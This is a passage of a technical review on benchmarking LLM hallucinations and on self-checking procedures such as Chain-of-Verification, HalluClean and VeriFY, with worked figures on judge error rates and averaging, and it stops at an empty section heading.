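The HalluHard benchmark, by Fan and colleagues, checks individual claims in conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. To save money, Fan and colleagues calculated the published rates from 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and all 200 in coding.

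Outside coding, models must cite a source for every factual claim. The judge samples five claims from each reply, searches for the cited sources and opens the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not fully support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

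SAFE, by contrast, reads only the snippets that Google returns, so it can reject a true claim when the supporting passage is deeper in the document. Fan and colleagues found that this missing context explained half of the cases where SAFE was wrong and their judge was right.

In coding, where models seldom cite anything, the judge looks for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. One such error makes the whole reply a hallucination. These are the rates for some of the models, in per cent:

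| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking off | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
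| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | 75.8 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking on | 76.8 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 |

Web search lowered both averages a good deal, though GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions, as did Opus 4.5 in coding. Search is also better at finding a real source than at ensuring that the source supports the claim. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's faulty references from 28% to 6%, but 52% of claims still had unsupported content, down from 74%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

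These rates differ from the share of statements that are false, because a true statement fails if it is attached to the wrong paper. The judge once rejected a reference because its page range ended at 644 instead of 645. Sampling five claims per reply stops a wordy model from dominating the count, but it measures only precision, so a model that makes a few safe claims will score better than one that gives a fuller answer with some mistakes.

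Hallucination rates rose in later turns in the three fields with citations. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier errors. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the faulty references from the first turn reappeared later, so this kind of repetition can explain only part of the rise. The later questions are also different and may be harder. In coding, rates fell in later turns, perhaps because conversations moved from "build this" to "fix this function", which leaves less to invent.

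Turning thinking on reduced GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate by 5 points and GPT-5's by 7, but it made no useful difference overall to DeepSeek-V3.2, which hallucinated more on coding questions. More reasoning effort did not reliably lower the rate further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high, while Opus 4.5's stayed between 45% and 46% at all three of its settings. Fan and colleagues suggest that models which reason more write longer and more detailed replies, with more sources to get wrong. Each legal figure comes from only 100 conversations, so some of the differences between settings may be noise.

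They also ran a separate test of 350 short questions, some about obscure papers and artworks and some about invented ones. Models usually declined to answer questions about the invented items but guessed about the obscure ones. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 abstained more often, while DeepSeek's model abstained less often. Thinking can therefore make a model answer more or less often, as well as affect how well it answers.

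### Producing hallucinations and spotting them

HaluEval, a collection from 2023, tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations, while the tests described so far count errors in what a model writes. It contains hallucinated answers, summaries and dialogue replies that ChatGPT wrote for the purpose. The model under test has to say whether a given text contains a hallucination, and its score is the share of texts it classifies correctly. Some testers instead have models write new answers using HaluEval's questions and passages, so a "HaluEval score" may refer to either kind of test.

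Models that are better at finding false facts do not necessarily write fewer of them. Monperrus also gave five models the list of known false facts about him and asked them to identify which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro did best, finding 88% of the errors, and 99% of its matches were right, but its own biography of Monperrus contained four false facts. GPT-4o mini did worst, finding 34%, and wrote a biography with none. The list made errors much easier to find than they would be in practice, and no model could have used it to find an error that was not already on it.

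A procedure that checks and revises a draft needs some ability to detect hallucinations, but a better score on a detection test shows only that the checking stage might work. To find out whether the procedure reduces hallucinations, researchers have to count them in the final text.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of these tests use a model as the judge, and its mistakes distort the measured rate. Let h be the true hallucination rate, s the share of hallucinations the judge catches, and f the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. The rate it will report, on average, is

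Measured rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. If the true hallucination rate is 10%, the measured rate is 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. If the true rate falls to 5%, the measured rate is 4% + 4.75% = 8.75%. The true rate has halved, but the measured rate has fallen by only 30%. A model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 5%.

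Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state the same relation for accuracy and show how to reverse it:

True rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For a measured 8.75%, this gives 3.75 / 75 = 5%. However, s and f have to come from human-labelled answers, and a small sample gives only rough values. In one of their examples, it took about 200 labelled answers to narrow the estimate to a range just under 10 points wide, which would be too wide to confirm a fall of 5 points.

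Recent checks suggest that wrongly flagging sound answers is often a larger problem than missing hallucinations. Tamber and colleagues built a judge called FaithJudge, which is given people's labels for nine other summaries of the same article. On FaithBench it caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and flagged 27 of 203 sound summaries. In a check for *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It missed only 4 of 873 wrong answers but flagged 83 of 980 correct ones. The correct answers it flagged were typically hedged or incomplete.

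*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested a judge on the records of AI agents doing industrial tasks. The judge caught 92% of the runs with hallucinations, and 80% of the runs it flagged contained one. The second figure is high because most of the runs contained hallucinations, which left few runs without them to flag by mistake. The published figures fit a sample with about 71 hallucination-free runs, of which the judge wrongly flagged 36.

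The table shows how each judge would report a true fall from 10% to 5%, if its error rates stayed the same.

| Material | Hallucinations caught | Sound items flagged | Measured rates | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard news summaries | 81% | 13% | 20.1% to 16.7% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA answers | 99.5% | 8.5% | 17.6% to 13.0% | 26% |
| Agent runs | 92% | 51% | 54.8% to 52.8% | 4% |

When hallucinations are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the sound items noticeably inflates the measured hallucination rate. The TruthfulQA judge caught almost all hallucinations, but the improvement measured with it would still be only about half the real one.

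Judges do better on some material. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucinated code, compared its judge with human labels on 138 responses. The judge caught 93% of the hallucinations, and 89% of the responses it flagged were hallucinations. HalluHard's judge agreed with people on whether a source supported a claim 88% of the time, compared with 92.5% between two people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several model judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims from AI search, and two human annotators agreed on 88% of a smaller sample. Many of the disagreements in the last two studies were about how strict to be, such as whether a loose paraphrase counts as supported.

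Human labels can also be wrong. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the summaries in QAGS-C and SummEval. Two of the study's authors then read the models' reasons and settled the disputed cases. Where both models disagreed with the original label, the two reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. Their role in the study and the reasons they read may have swayed them.

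If a judge has the same error rates for every model, its errors shrink the measured difference between two models but do not reverse it, provided the judge is better than chance. If its error rates differ between models, they can reverse it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with a single pair of error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, at 33 points. A correction that used labelled answers from each model separately put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

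The same thing could happen in a test of structured reasoning. Suppose the true rate is 10% with and without a reasoning stage, but the revised answers are more polished, and the judge detects 60% of their hallucinations instead of 80%. With a 5% false alarm rate, the measured rate drops from 12.5% to 10.5%, so the reasoning stage appears to remove about a sixth of the hallucinations even though it removes none. To rule this out, people have to label a sample of answers from both versions, preferably without knowing which version each answer came from.

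### Combining results from different tasks

A study that covers several tasks usually ends with an average, and its conclusion can depend on which kind of average it uses. Suppose a procedure reduces hallucination from 40% to 20% on one task and raises it from 2% to 3% on another.

| | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 40% | 20% | −20 | −50% |
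| Second task | 2% | 3% | +1 | +50% |
| Average | 21% | 11.5% | −9.5 | 0% |

The average relative change is zero, so a researcher could report that the procedure made no difference. The same researcher could also report that it cut the average rate from 21% to 11.5%, a fall of 9.5 points, or 45%. Averaging relative changes gives rare errors as much weight as common ones, while the average change in points depends mostly on the task that started with the most errors. Averaging relative changes can also show an increase when there was none. If a task's error rate halves and then doubles, it returns to its starting value, but the average of −50% and +100% is a rise of 25%.

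HalluHard's average also mixes units, counting claims in three fields and whole replies in the fourth, coding. When GPT-5.2 with thinking was also given web search, its average fell by 15.6 points. The largest fall in points was in medicine, from 74.0% to 48.8%, and the largest relative fall was in coding, from 32.2% to 15.8%. If the coding judge had counted individual function calls, the coding rates would probably have been much lower, and the average would have changed even though the model's answers were the same.

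Equal weights also assume that people request each task equally often. In the example with two tasks, the procedure prevents 20 hallucinations per 100 requests on the first task and adds one per 100 on the second. If fewer than one request in 21 is for the first task, users will see more hallucinations after the change.

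## Tests of procedures that plan, check and revise

The most direct way to test a staged procedure is to compare the number of false statements in a model's first draft with the number in its final text. Both come from the same model answering the same questions, so a difference in training cannot explain the result. But the two counts don't show how many false statements the procedure corrected, how many it only removed, or how many true statements it made false.

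### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification in 2023 with Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. They compared four versions, which differ mainly in what the prompt contains when the model answers its own check questions. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in one call, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers them in a second call that contains only the questions. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate call. The "factor+revise" version adds a further call per question, in which the model compares the answer with the draft and marks any inconsistency.

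The results support hiding the draft, because models tend to repeat a draft they can see. When the model had to list people with a given profession and birthplace, 29% of its final names were correct if it could see the draft, compared with 36% in the two-step version. For biographies, the share of supported facts was 61% in the joint version, 64% in the factored version and 71% with the extra comparison.

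The table shows the average number of correct and false items per answer, using the version that scored best on each task. The figures for biographies were calculated from the average number of facts and the share that FActScore counted as supported.

| Task | Correct, baseline | Correct, after checks | False, baseline | False, after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
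| Members of a Wikipedia category | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.05 | 1.52 |
| Biographies | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

In all three tasks, the answers contained far fewer false items and were much shorter. In the first task, the average list shrank from about 3.5 names to about one. The lists lost more than a third of their correct names, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call a relatively small loss. Still, the procedure did better than shortening the lists at random, which would have left about 0.18 correct names per list instead of 0.38. The biographies lost much less correct information, about half a supported fact each, while the number of unsupported facts halved.

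A fourth task used 418 closed-book questions with several parts, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. The share of the model's answers that were right rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of the expected answers that it gave rose from 38% to 46%. Deleting doubtful items could produce the first improvement but not the second, so the checks must have helped the model recall facts on this task.

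One reason may be that a check question is often easier than the original request. Recalling where a given politician was born is easier than listing politicians born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names in the birthplace lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones, because the model tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

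Plain step-by-step prompting didn't have the same effect. With Llama 2 70B Chat, it lowered the share of correct names in the birthplace task from 12% to 8% and left the biography score almost unchanged, at about 41%. Chain-of-Verification was run on a different model, so the two techniques can't be compared directly.

A check can also remove something true. The paper illustrates the comparison step with a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The model answers a check question about when Texas seceded from Mexico with 1836, which is supposed to reveal an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later. A model that followed the example would mark a true statement as doubtful.

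The model can also make the opposite error and confirm its own mistake. All the calls draw on the same stored knowledge, so hiding the draft won't help when that knowledge is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering, where the facts are detailed and change often. In the biography test, a commercial system with search still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

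### Reviewing an answer without outside help

A month after the Chain-of-Verification paper, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois published a much less encouraging result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. They gave it no sources, no tools and no hints about whether its answers were right. The table shows accuracy in per cent before the review and after two rounds.

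| Questions | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 74.7 | 95.5 | 89.0 |
| Common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8 | 41.8 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| Linked facts, closed-book (HotpotQA) | 26.0 | 25.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy fell in every case. GPT-4's drop on HotpotQA amounts to only six answers, since the test had 100 questions, but accuracy also fell for two other models. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply on common-sense questions because these are multiple-choice, with wrong options that look relevant, and asking the model to look for problems nudges it towards a different option.

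Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review, but Huang and colleagues found that two of them had used the answer key to decide when to stop. If the model's first answer was right, the review ended there, so accuracy could not fall. With the answer key, GPT-4's score on the HotpotQA questions rose from 49% to 59%, but a user who needs the model's answer would not have the key.

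Another study used a writing task with set constraints, but its first prompt explained the requirements less fully than its feedback prompt did. In a rerun with the study's own prompts, revision raised the score from 53 to 61. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 82 before revision and 75 after. Extra model calls can also make a method look better than it is if the comparison method gets only one call.

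According to a second paper from late 2023, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, the difficulty lies in finding errors, since models can correct them when told where they are.

Both sets of results can be right, because the methods and the tasks differ. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers narrow factual questions without seeing its draft. With the review prompts, it sees the whole answer and is asked to find faults. A checker can remove weak facts from a biography that has sixteen of mixed quality, but it can only keep or change a short answer.

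Later work has replaced the question of whether models can correct themselves with the question of when it pays. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers and counted the changes in each direction. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Two rates decide the outcome: the recovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers that revision puts right, and the harm rate, which is the share of right answers that it spoils. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, then

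Change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

It follows that revision helps only if

A < recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers to the reading questions and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. At those rates, accuracy improves only when fewer than about 87% of the first answers are right, and this model had started at 89%. It corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159, so its accuracy fell slightly. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19% of its right answers in maths but still gained 25 points, because most of its first answers were wrong.

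A revision step that helped an older model may do nothing for a better one, or hurt it, even if the step works as well as before. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared self-correction methods on common sense, maths and code. It likewise found that these methods can raise accuracy, but that they take a lot of time and add little to models that already reason at length.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to the reading questions, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while pushing models harder to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model changed none of its readable answers during revision and got 533 of 1,319 maths problems right both before and after.

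A system could revise only the answers that look doubtful, and Zhang trained small classifiers to pick them out from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For one Qwen model on the reading questions, accuracy was 81% with no revision, 72% with revision every time and 86% with the classifier. On another task, the classifier missed a gain of almost 28 points because it never allowed the revisions that would have produced it. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the saved records don't establish that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

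Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks on which a second pass improves a model's answers. Their clearest case is a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but straightforward to check. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, removed on average about two thirds of their errors on these puzzles, and no model changed more than about 2 correct answers per 100 questions to wrong ones.

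Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, were very different. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11% to 13.5% on the exam's multiple-choice questions. It corrected wrong answers on 11% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%, so it kept fewer than a quarter of its original right answers. That looks more like picking again than finding mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was steadier but gained only about one point.

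Short factual questions are usually more like the exam than the puzzles, because they contain nothing to check an answer against.

### HalluClean

HalluClean is a more elaborate procedure, and its published tables are detailed enough to show where its gains come from. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, give the model a text that may contain a hallucination and take it through four steps:

1. The model reads a short description of the task and writes a plan for checking the text.
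2. It carries out the plan and writes down its reasoning.
3. It reads that reasoning and decides, yes or no, whether the text contains a hallucination.
4. If the decision is yes, it writes a revised version based on the reasoning.

The procedure Zhao and Zhang tested uses no search and no special training. The model is given texts from existing test collections instead of writing its own first drafts. For question answering, dialogue and summaries, the texts come from HaluEval, with 200 hallucinated and 200 sound texts for each task. Zhao and Zhang added 400 maths problems, half of them impossible to answer, and 300 pairs of statements, half of them contradictory. The study therefore tests how well a model cleans up supplied text, and does not show whether it can find its own errors.

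The simplest baseline asks a model directly whether the text contains a hallucination and, if so, has it write a revision. Others are step-by-step prompting, a prompt called Plan-and-Solve, and ChatProtect, an earlier method for finding contradictions. Two measures then describe the result. The reduction rate compares the number of hallucinations before and after revision, with GPT-4o mini judging the revised text. The revision success rate is the share of revisions that come close in meaning to a reference answer, according to an automatic similarity score. (For maths problems it checks the stated reason why the problem has no answer.)

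With GPT-3.5, HalluClean's reduction rate on question answering was 72.5%, compared with 20.5% for asking directly. Its revision success rate was only 25.5%. The paper defines this rate as a share of the hallucinations that the model identified, but the figures for this task fit a denominator of all 200 hallucinated answers. In that case, about 35% of the revisions matched the reference. With either denominator, most of the hallucinations that HalluClean reportedly removed were not replaced with the expected answer.

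More structure did not always help. On question answering, step-by-step prompting had a reduction rate of 13.0%, worse than asking directly, and Plan-and-Solve only matched asking directly. On dialogue, the reduction rate was 11.5% for Plan-and-Solve, 57.5% for asking directly and 89.0% for HalluClean. Plan-and-Solve and HalluClean both make a plan and carry it out, so planning alone can't explain the difference between them.

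### What HalluClean flags

The paper's detection scores help to explain it. They measure how well each method separates the hallucinated texts from the sound ones, and it is possible to work back from them to the underlying counts. Let H be the number of hallucinated texts that a method catches and F the number of sound texts that it wrongly flags. With 200 of each,

Accuracy = (H + 200 − F) / 400

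F1 = 2H / (H + F + 200)

When asked directly about the question-answering texts, GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 59.3% and an F1 of 33.5%, which implies that it caught 41 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 4 sound answers. HalluClean had an accuracy of 66.5% and an F1 of 67.8%, which implies that it caught 141 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 75 sound answers. The procedure therefore caught 100 more hallucinations but wrongly flagged 71 more sound answers.

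The same calculation works for the other tasks and for the paper's ablation, which adds the parts of HalluClean one at a time. Each cell of the table gives the number of hallucinated texts caught, then the number of sound texts wrongly flagged. Each task has 200 texts of each kind, except contradictions, which has 150 of each.

| Task | Direct question | Task description added | Plan and reasoning added |
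|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 41 / 4 | 53 / 17 | 141 / 75 |
| Dialogue | 115 / 51 | 149 / 78 | 178 / 101 |
| Summaries | 29 / 6 | 104 / 43 | 119 / 42 |
| Maths problems | 84 / 46 | 82 / 44 | 151 / 25 |
| Contradictions | 46 / 4 | 118 / 18 | 131 / 20 |

Structured reasoning helped the model catch many more of the impossible maths problems and raise fewer false alarms. On summaries and contradictions, most of the improvement came from the short task description, before the model did any planning. On dialogue, with the plan and reasoning added, the model caught 29 more hallucinations but also flagged 23 more sound replies. With the full procedure, it flagged just over half of all the sound replies.

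Plan-and-Solve's poor result on dialogue is the reverse of this. With that method, the model flagged only 38 of 400 texts, of which 23 were hallucinations and 15 were sound replies. It flagged 166 with the direct question and 279 with HalluClean. Much of the difference between the methods is in how readily they lead the model to flag a text.

The published reduction rates closely match the first number in each cell. On dialogue, for instance, 178 of 200 is 89.0%, the same as HalluClean's reduction rate. The match is equally close for summaries, maths problems and contradictions. For question answering, 141 of 200 is 70.5%, slightly below the published 72.5%, but another table in the paper gives 70.5% when GPT-4o mini, Llama or either of two DeepSeek models writes the revisions. Changing the revising model hardly affects the reduction rate, so the rate depends almost entirely on how many hallucinations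 the procedure detects. It does not count sound texts that the procedure rewrites.

That can make a worse method look better. On maths problems, ChatProtect had a reduction rate of 80.5% and HalluClean had 75.5%. By the calculation above, ChatProtect caught 161 of the impossible problems and HalluClean caught 151, but ChatProtect also flagged 74 of the answerable ones, while HalluClean flagged 25.

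With DeepSeek-V3, a better model, HalluClean raised accuracy on question answering only from 70.3% to 70.5%. It caught 50 more hallucinations (148, up from 98), which raised the reduction rate from 49% to 74%, but it also produced 49 more false alarms (66, up from 17). A paired test in the paper found that HalluClean made GPT-3.5 more accurate overall, though not significantly so on dialogue.

False alarms matter more outside a balanced test, because most answers people receive are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination. At the rates for GPT-3.5 on question answering, HalluClean would catch about 70 of them and send about 340 of the 900 sound answers for rewriting. If rewriting introduced false content into more than about one in five of those sound answers, there would be more false answers than before, even if HalluClean fixed every hallucination it caught. The study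 doesn't report how often that happens. But HalluClean's last prompt tells the model that the text contains hallucinated content, and that kind of pressure did the most harm in Zhang's comparison of prompts.

Two examples from the paper's error analysis show how the model can reject a correct answer. One question asks which role Gaten Matarazzo, an actor in *Stranger Things*, had played in a Broadway musical, and the supplied answer is "Benjamin". The model writes that "upon verification" he never appeared in the musical. He did appear in it, and the model had no means of verifying the claim. Another question asks which Lindsey Stirling video got 1.3 million views in a day. The model rejects the right song because its video has since passed 280 million views.

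The revision step can also add made-up information. In one of the maths problems, Randy has 58 blocks and uses 27 for a tower and fewer than 53 for a house, so the total he used can't be determined. The model correctly flags this, but then rewrites the problem so that the house takes 31 blocks, a number that isn't in the original. The paper presents this revision as a successful correction.

Zhao and Zhang also ran the question-answering test with background text supplied. HalluClean's accuracy rose to 82.3% and its F1 to 80.4%, which corresponds to 146 hallucinations caught and 17 sound answers wrongly flagged. HalluClean caught about as many hallucinations as it had without the text, but its false alarms fell by more than three quarters, so on these questions it had been limited more by missing evidence than by its method.

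### Training a model to check itself

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called VeriFY to train a model to go through the checking steps on its own, inside a single reply. The model writes a first answer, poses a related question and answers it, and then answers the original question again. If the first and last answers agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise it says it doesn't know.

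The training examples are built from trivia questions. The model being trained writes the answers, so that the examples reflect its own uncertainty, while a larger model writes the check questions and judges whether the answers agree. A good example of catching a mistake has to contain the mistake, so a model trained on it might learn the false claim. Altinisik and colleagues therefore leave the false answers visible but exclude them from the text that the model learns to reproduce.

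The table compares VeriFY with two simpler ways of making a model abstain. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency here means that the model declines when its repeated answers to a question disagree, and it needs no training. The figures are percentages of all trivia questions. Those for VeriFY come from the version whose training excludes everything up to and including the last false answer.

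| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| | Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| | Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| | VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 57.1 | 42.8 | 0.1 |
| | Knowledge probing | 41.1 | 8.1 | 50.8 |
| | Self-consistency | 52.7 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| | VeriFY | 51.7 | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
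| | Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| | Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 |
| | VeriFY | 75.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

For Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY cut the hallucination ratio by 12 points. The paper also reports how many abstentions fell on questions the original model had answered correctly, so the reduction can be split by source. About 10 of the 12 points came from withholding wrong answers and about 2 from net corrections. The model also withheld right answers to 4.5% of the questions, but it answered some others correctly for the first time, so the share of correct answers fell by only 2.3 points.

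On a test that deducts points for wrong answers, the trained model scores higher than the original if the penalty for each one is more than about 0.2 points. The tradeoff is worse for Llama-3.1-8B. Its correct answers fell by 4.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by 5.1, so its score improves only if the penalty is more than about 0.8 points.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that VeriFY works mainly by eliminating wrong answers rather than by discarding questions the model could have answered. This is fair in comparison with knowledge probing, which lowered Gemma-2-9B's correct answers by almost 13 points. But nearly all of the eliminated wrong answers became abstentions, so the method mostly teaches a model when to abstain, and does this fairly well.

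VeriFY's advantage over self-consistency depends on the model. For Gemma-2-9B the two are almost level, and they stay close on HotpotQA, which VeriFY was not trained or tuned on. On those questions, 54% of attempted answers were correct with VeriFY and 56% with self-consistency, up from 44% for the original model. Self-consistency did very badly on some other models. With it, Qwen2.5-3B answered only about 16% of the trivia questions, and Altinisik and colleagues suggest that small models are poor at judging whether their own samples agree.

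Training a model on checking steps does not guarantee that it will become cautious. After training on checking examples written by Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on only 0.3% of the questions and was about as accurate as before this training. The examples had the same structure as the earlier ones, but they reflected Gemma's uncertainty rather than Qwen's.

The Qatar Computing Research Institute, where VeriFY was developed, already uses the method in Fanar 2.0, its Arabic and English system. In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe training the system's 27-billion-parameter model on the same kind of checking steps, together with knowledge probing. In a set of safety tests, the model scored 59.5 for hallucination, where higher is better. Google's Gemma-3-27B-it, which shares the same base model, scored 58.3.

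The 1.2-point difference is weak evidence about self-verification, because the two models also differ in their data and in most of their later training, and knowledge probing could account for the whole difference. The single score also doesn't separate abstentions from corrections, so it cannot show whether Fanar gave up correct answers to reach it. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from another family, scored 72.1 in the same tests.

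### Staged checks with retrieval

Some procedures combine checking with a search for evidence. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a contest in which models answer questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. A correct answer scored 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1.

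Their system first uses a small model to decide whether a question needs outside information. If it does, the system searches, ranks the results by relevance and keeps at most three passages. A larger model then answers the question twice, once with the passages and once without, and compares the two. A final stage based on Chain-of-Verification breaks the question into parts, checks each part and gives the answer a confidence score. If the answers agree and the score is high enough, the system returns the answer written with the passages. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

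The percentages in the paper fit a test of 104 questions, which gives these counts:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model alone | 26 | 62 | 16 |
| Standard system with search | 29 | 65 | 10 |
| Staged system without either check | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Staged system with only the comparison of answers | 5 | 0 | 99 |
| Full staged system | 15 | 3 | 86 |

Search alone did not reduce hallucination. The model answered more questions, which added three correct answers and three wrong ones. The full system cut wrong answers from 65 to 3, but it also cut correct answers from 29 to 15 and declined to answer 86 of the 104 questions.

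The checks cannot correct anything, because the rules allow the system only to give the answer it has already written or to abstain. The large fall in wrong answers therefore comes from withholding them. The system chose well which answers to withhold, since the share of its attempted answers that were wrong fell from 69% to 17%. If the standard system had kept 18 of its 94 answers at random, about 6 would have been correct and 12 wrong.

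Surprisingly, the versions without the full set of checks gave even fewer wrong answers, because they declined almost everything. Adding the Chain-of-Verification stage to the comparison of answers raised the number of wrong answers from 0 to 3 and the number of correct ones from 5 to 15. Although this stage is meant to catch hallucinations, in this system it mainly let good answers through, and it would look harmful if judged only by the hallucination ratio.

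Chen and colleagues set their confidence thresholds with the contest's penalty for wrong answers in mind, and the penalty favoured their staged system. It had a net score of 11.5%, compared with −34.6% for the standard system, and came third in that part of the contest. Without the penalty, the standard system would have scored higher, with 29 correct answers to the staged system's 15. The staged system scores higher when the penalty exceeds about 0.23 points per wrong answer.

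## Tests that switch reasoning on and off in one model

Testers can ask one model the same questions with its thinking mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, so both have the same stored knowledge. A gap between two separately trained models could come from differences in their training texts rather than from reasoning. However, switching modes in one model still changes more than whether it produces a reasoning trace.

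### What else the switch changes

Testers control reasoning in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, through the prompt. To turn reasoning off, their software adds an empty reasoning block after the question, and the model then answers directly.

When testers switch reasoning on or off, they often also change the sampling settings, which control how random each word choice is. Gekhman and colleagues used the same settings for both modes of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for Qwen3-32B they followed the developer's advice, which differs by mode. The model chose each word from the most likely candidates that together held 80% of the probability with thinking off, and 95% with thinking on. The lower limit makes unlikely answers harder to reach, which matters in a test that allows a hundred attempts. But the off mode also had a slightly higher temperature, which adds variety, so the net effect is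 hard to predict.

A model may still reason with thinking switched off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave hard competition maths problems to Qwen3-8B with thinking off. It solved 24% and wrote about 4,060 tokens per answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, solved 7% and wrote about 1,730. Qwen3 had moved some of its reasoning into the visible answer, where it used words such as "wait" to reconsider. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three sets of maths and science questions, a judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers written with thinking off. An on/off test in maths therefore compares a lot of reasoning with a little. The problem is probably smaller for factual questions, where the answer is often a name or a date.

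How much a model still reasons with thinking switched off depends on how the developer trained the two modes. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on direct answers only and another on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning. On a standard set of maths problems, the first copy scored 53% with answers of about 430 tokens. The second, with thinking switched off, scored 77% with answers of about 2,970 tokens. A small gap between the modes may therefore mean that thinking has little effect, or that the model still reasons with thinking off.

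### A hundred attempts at each question

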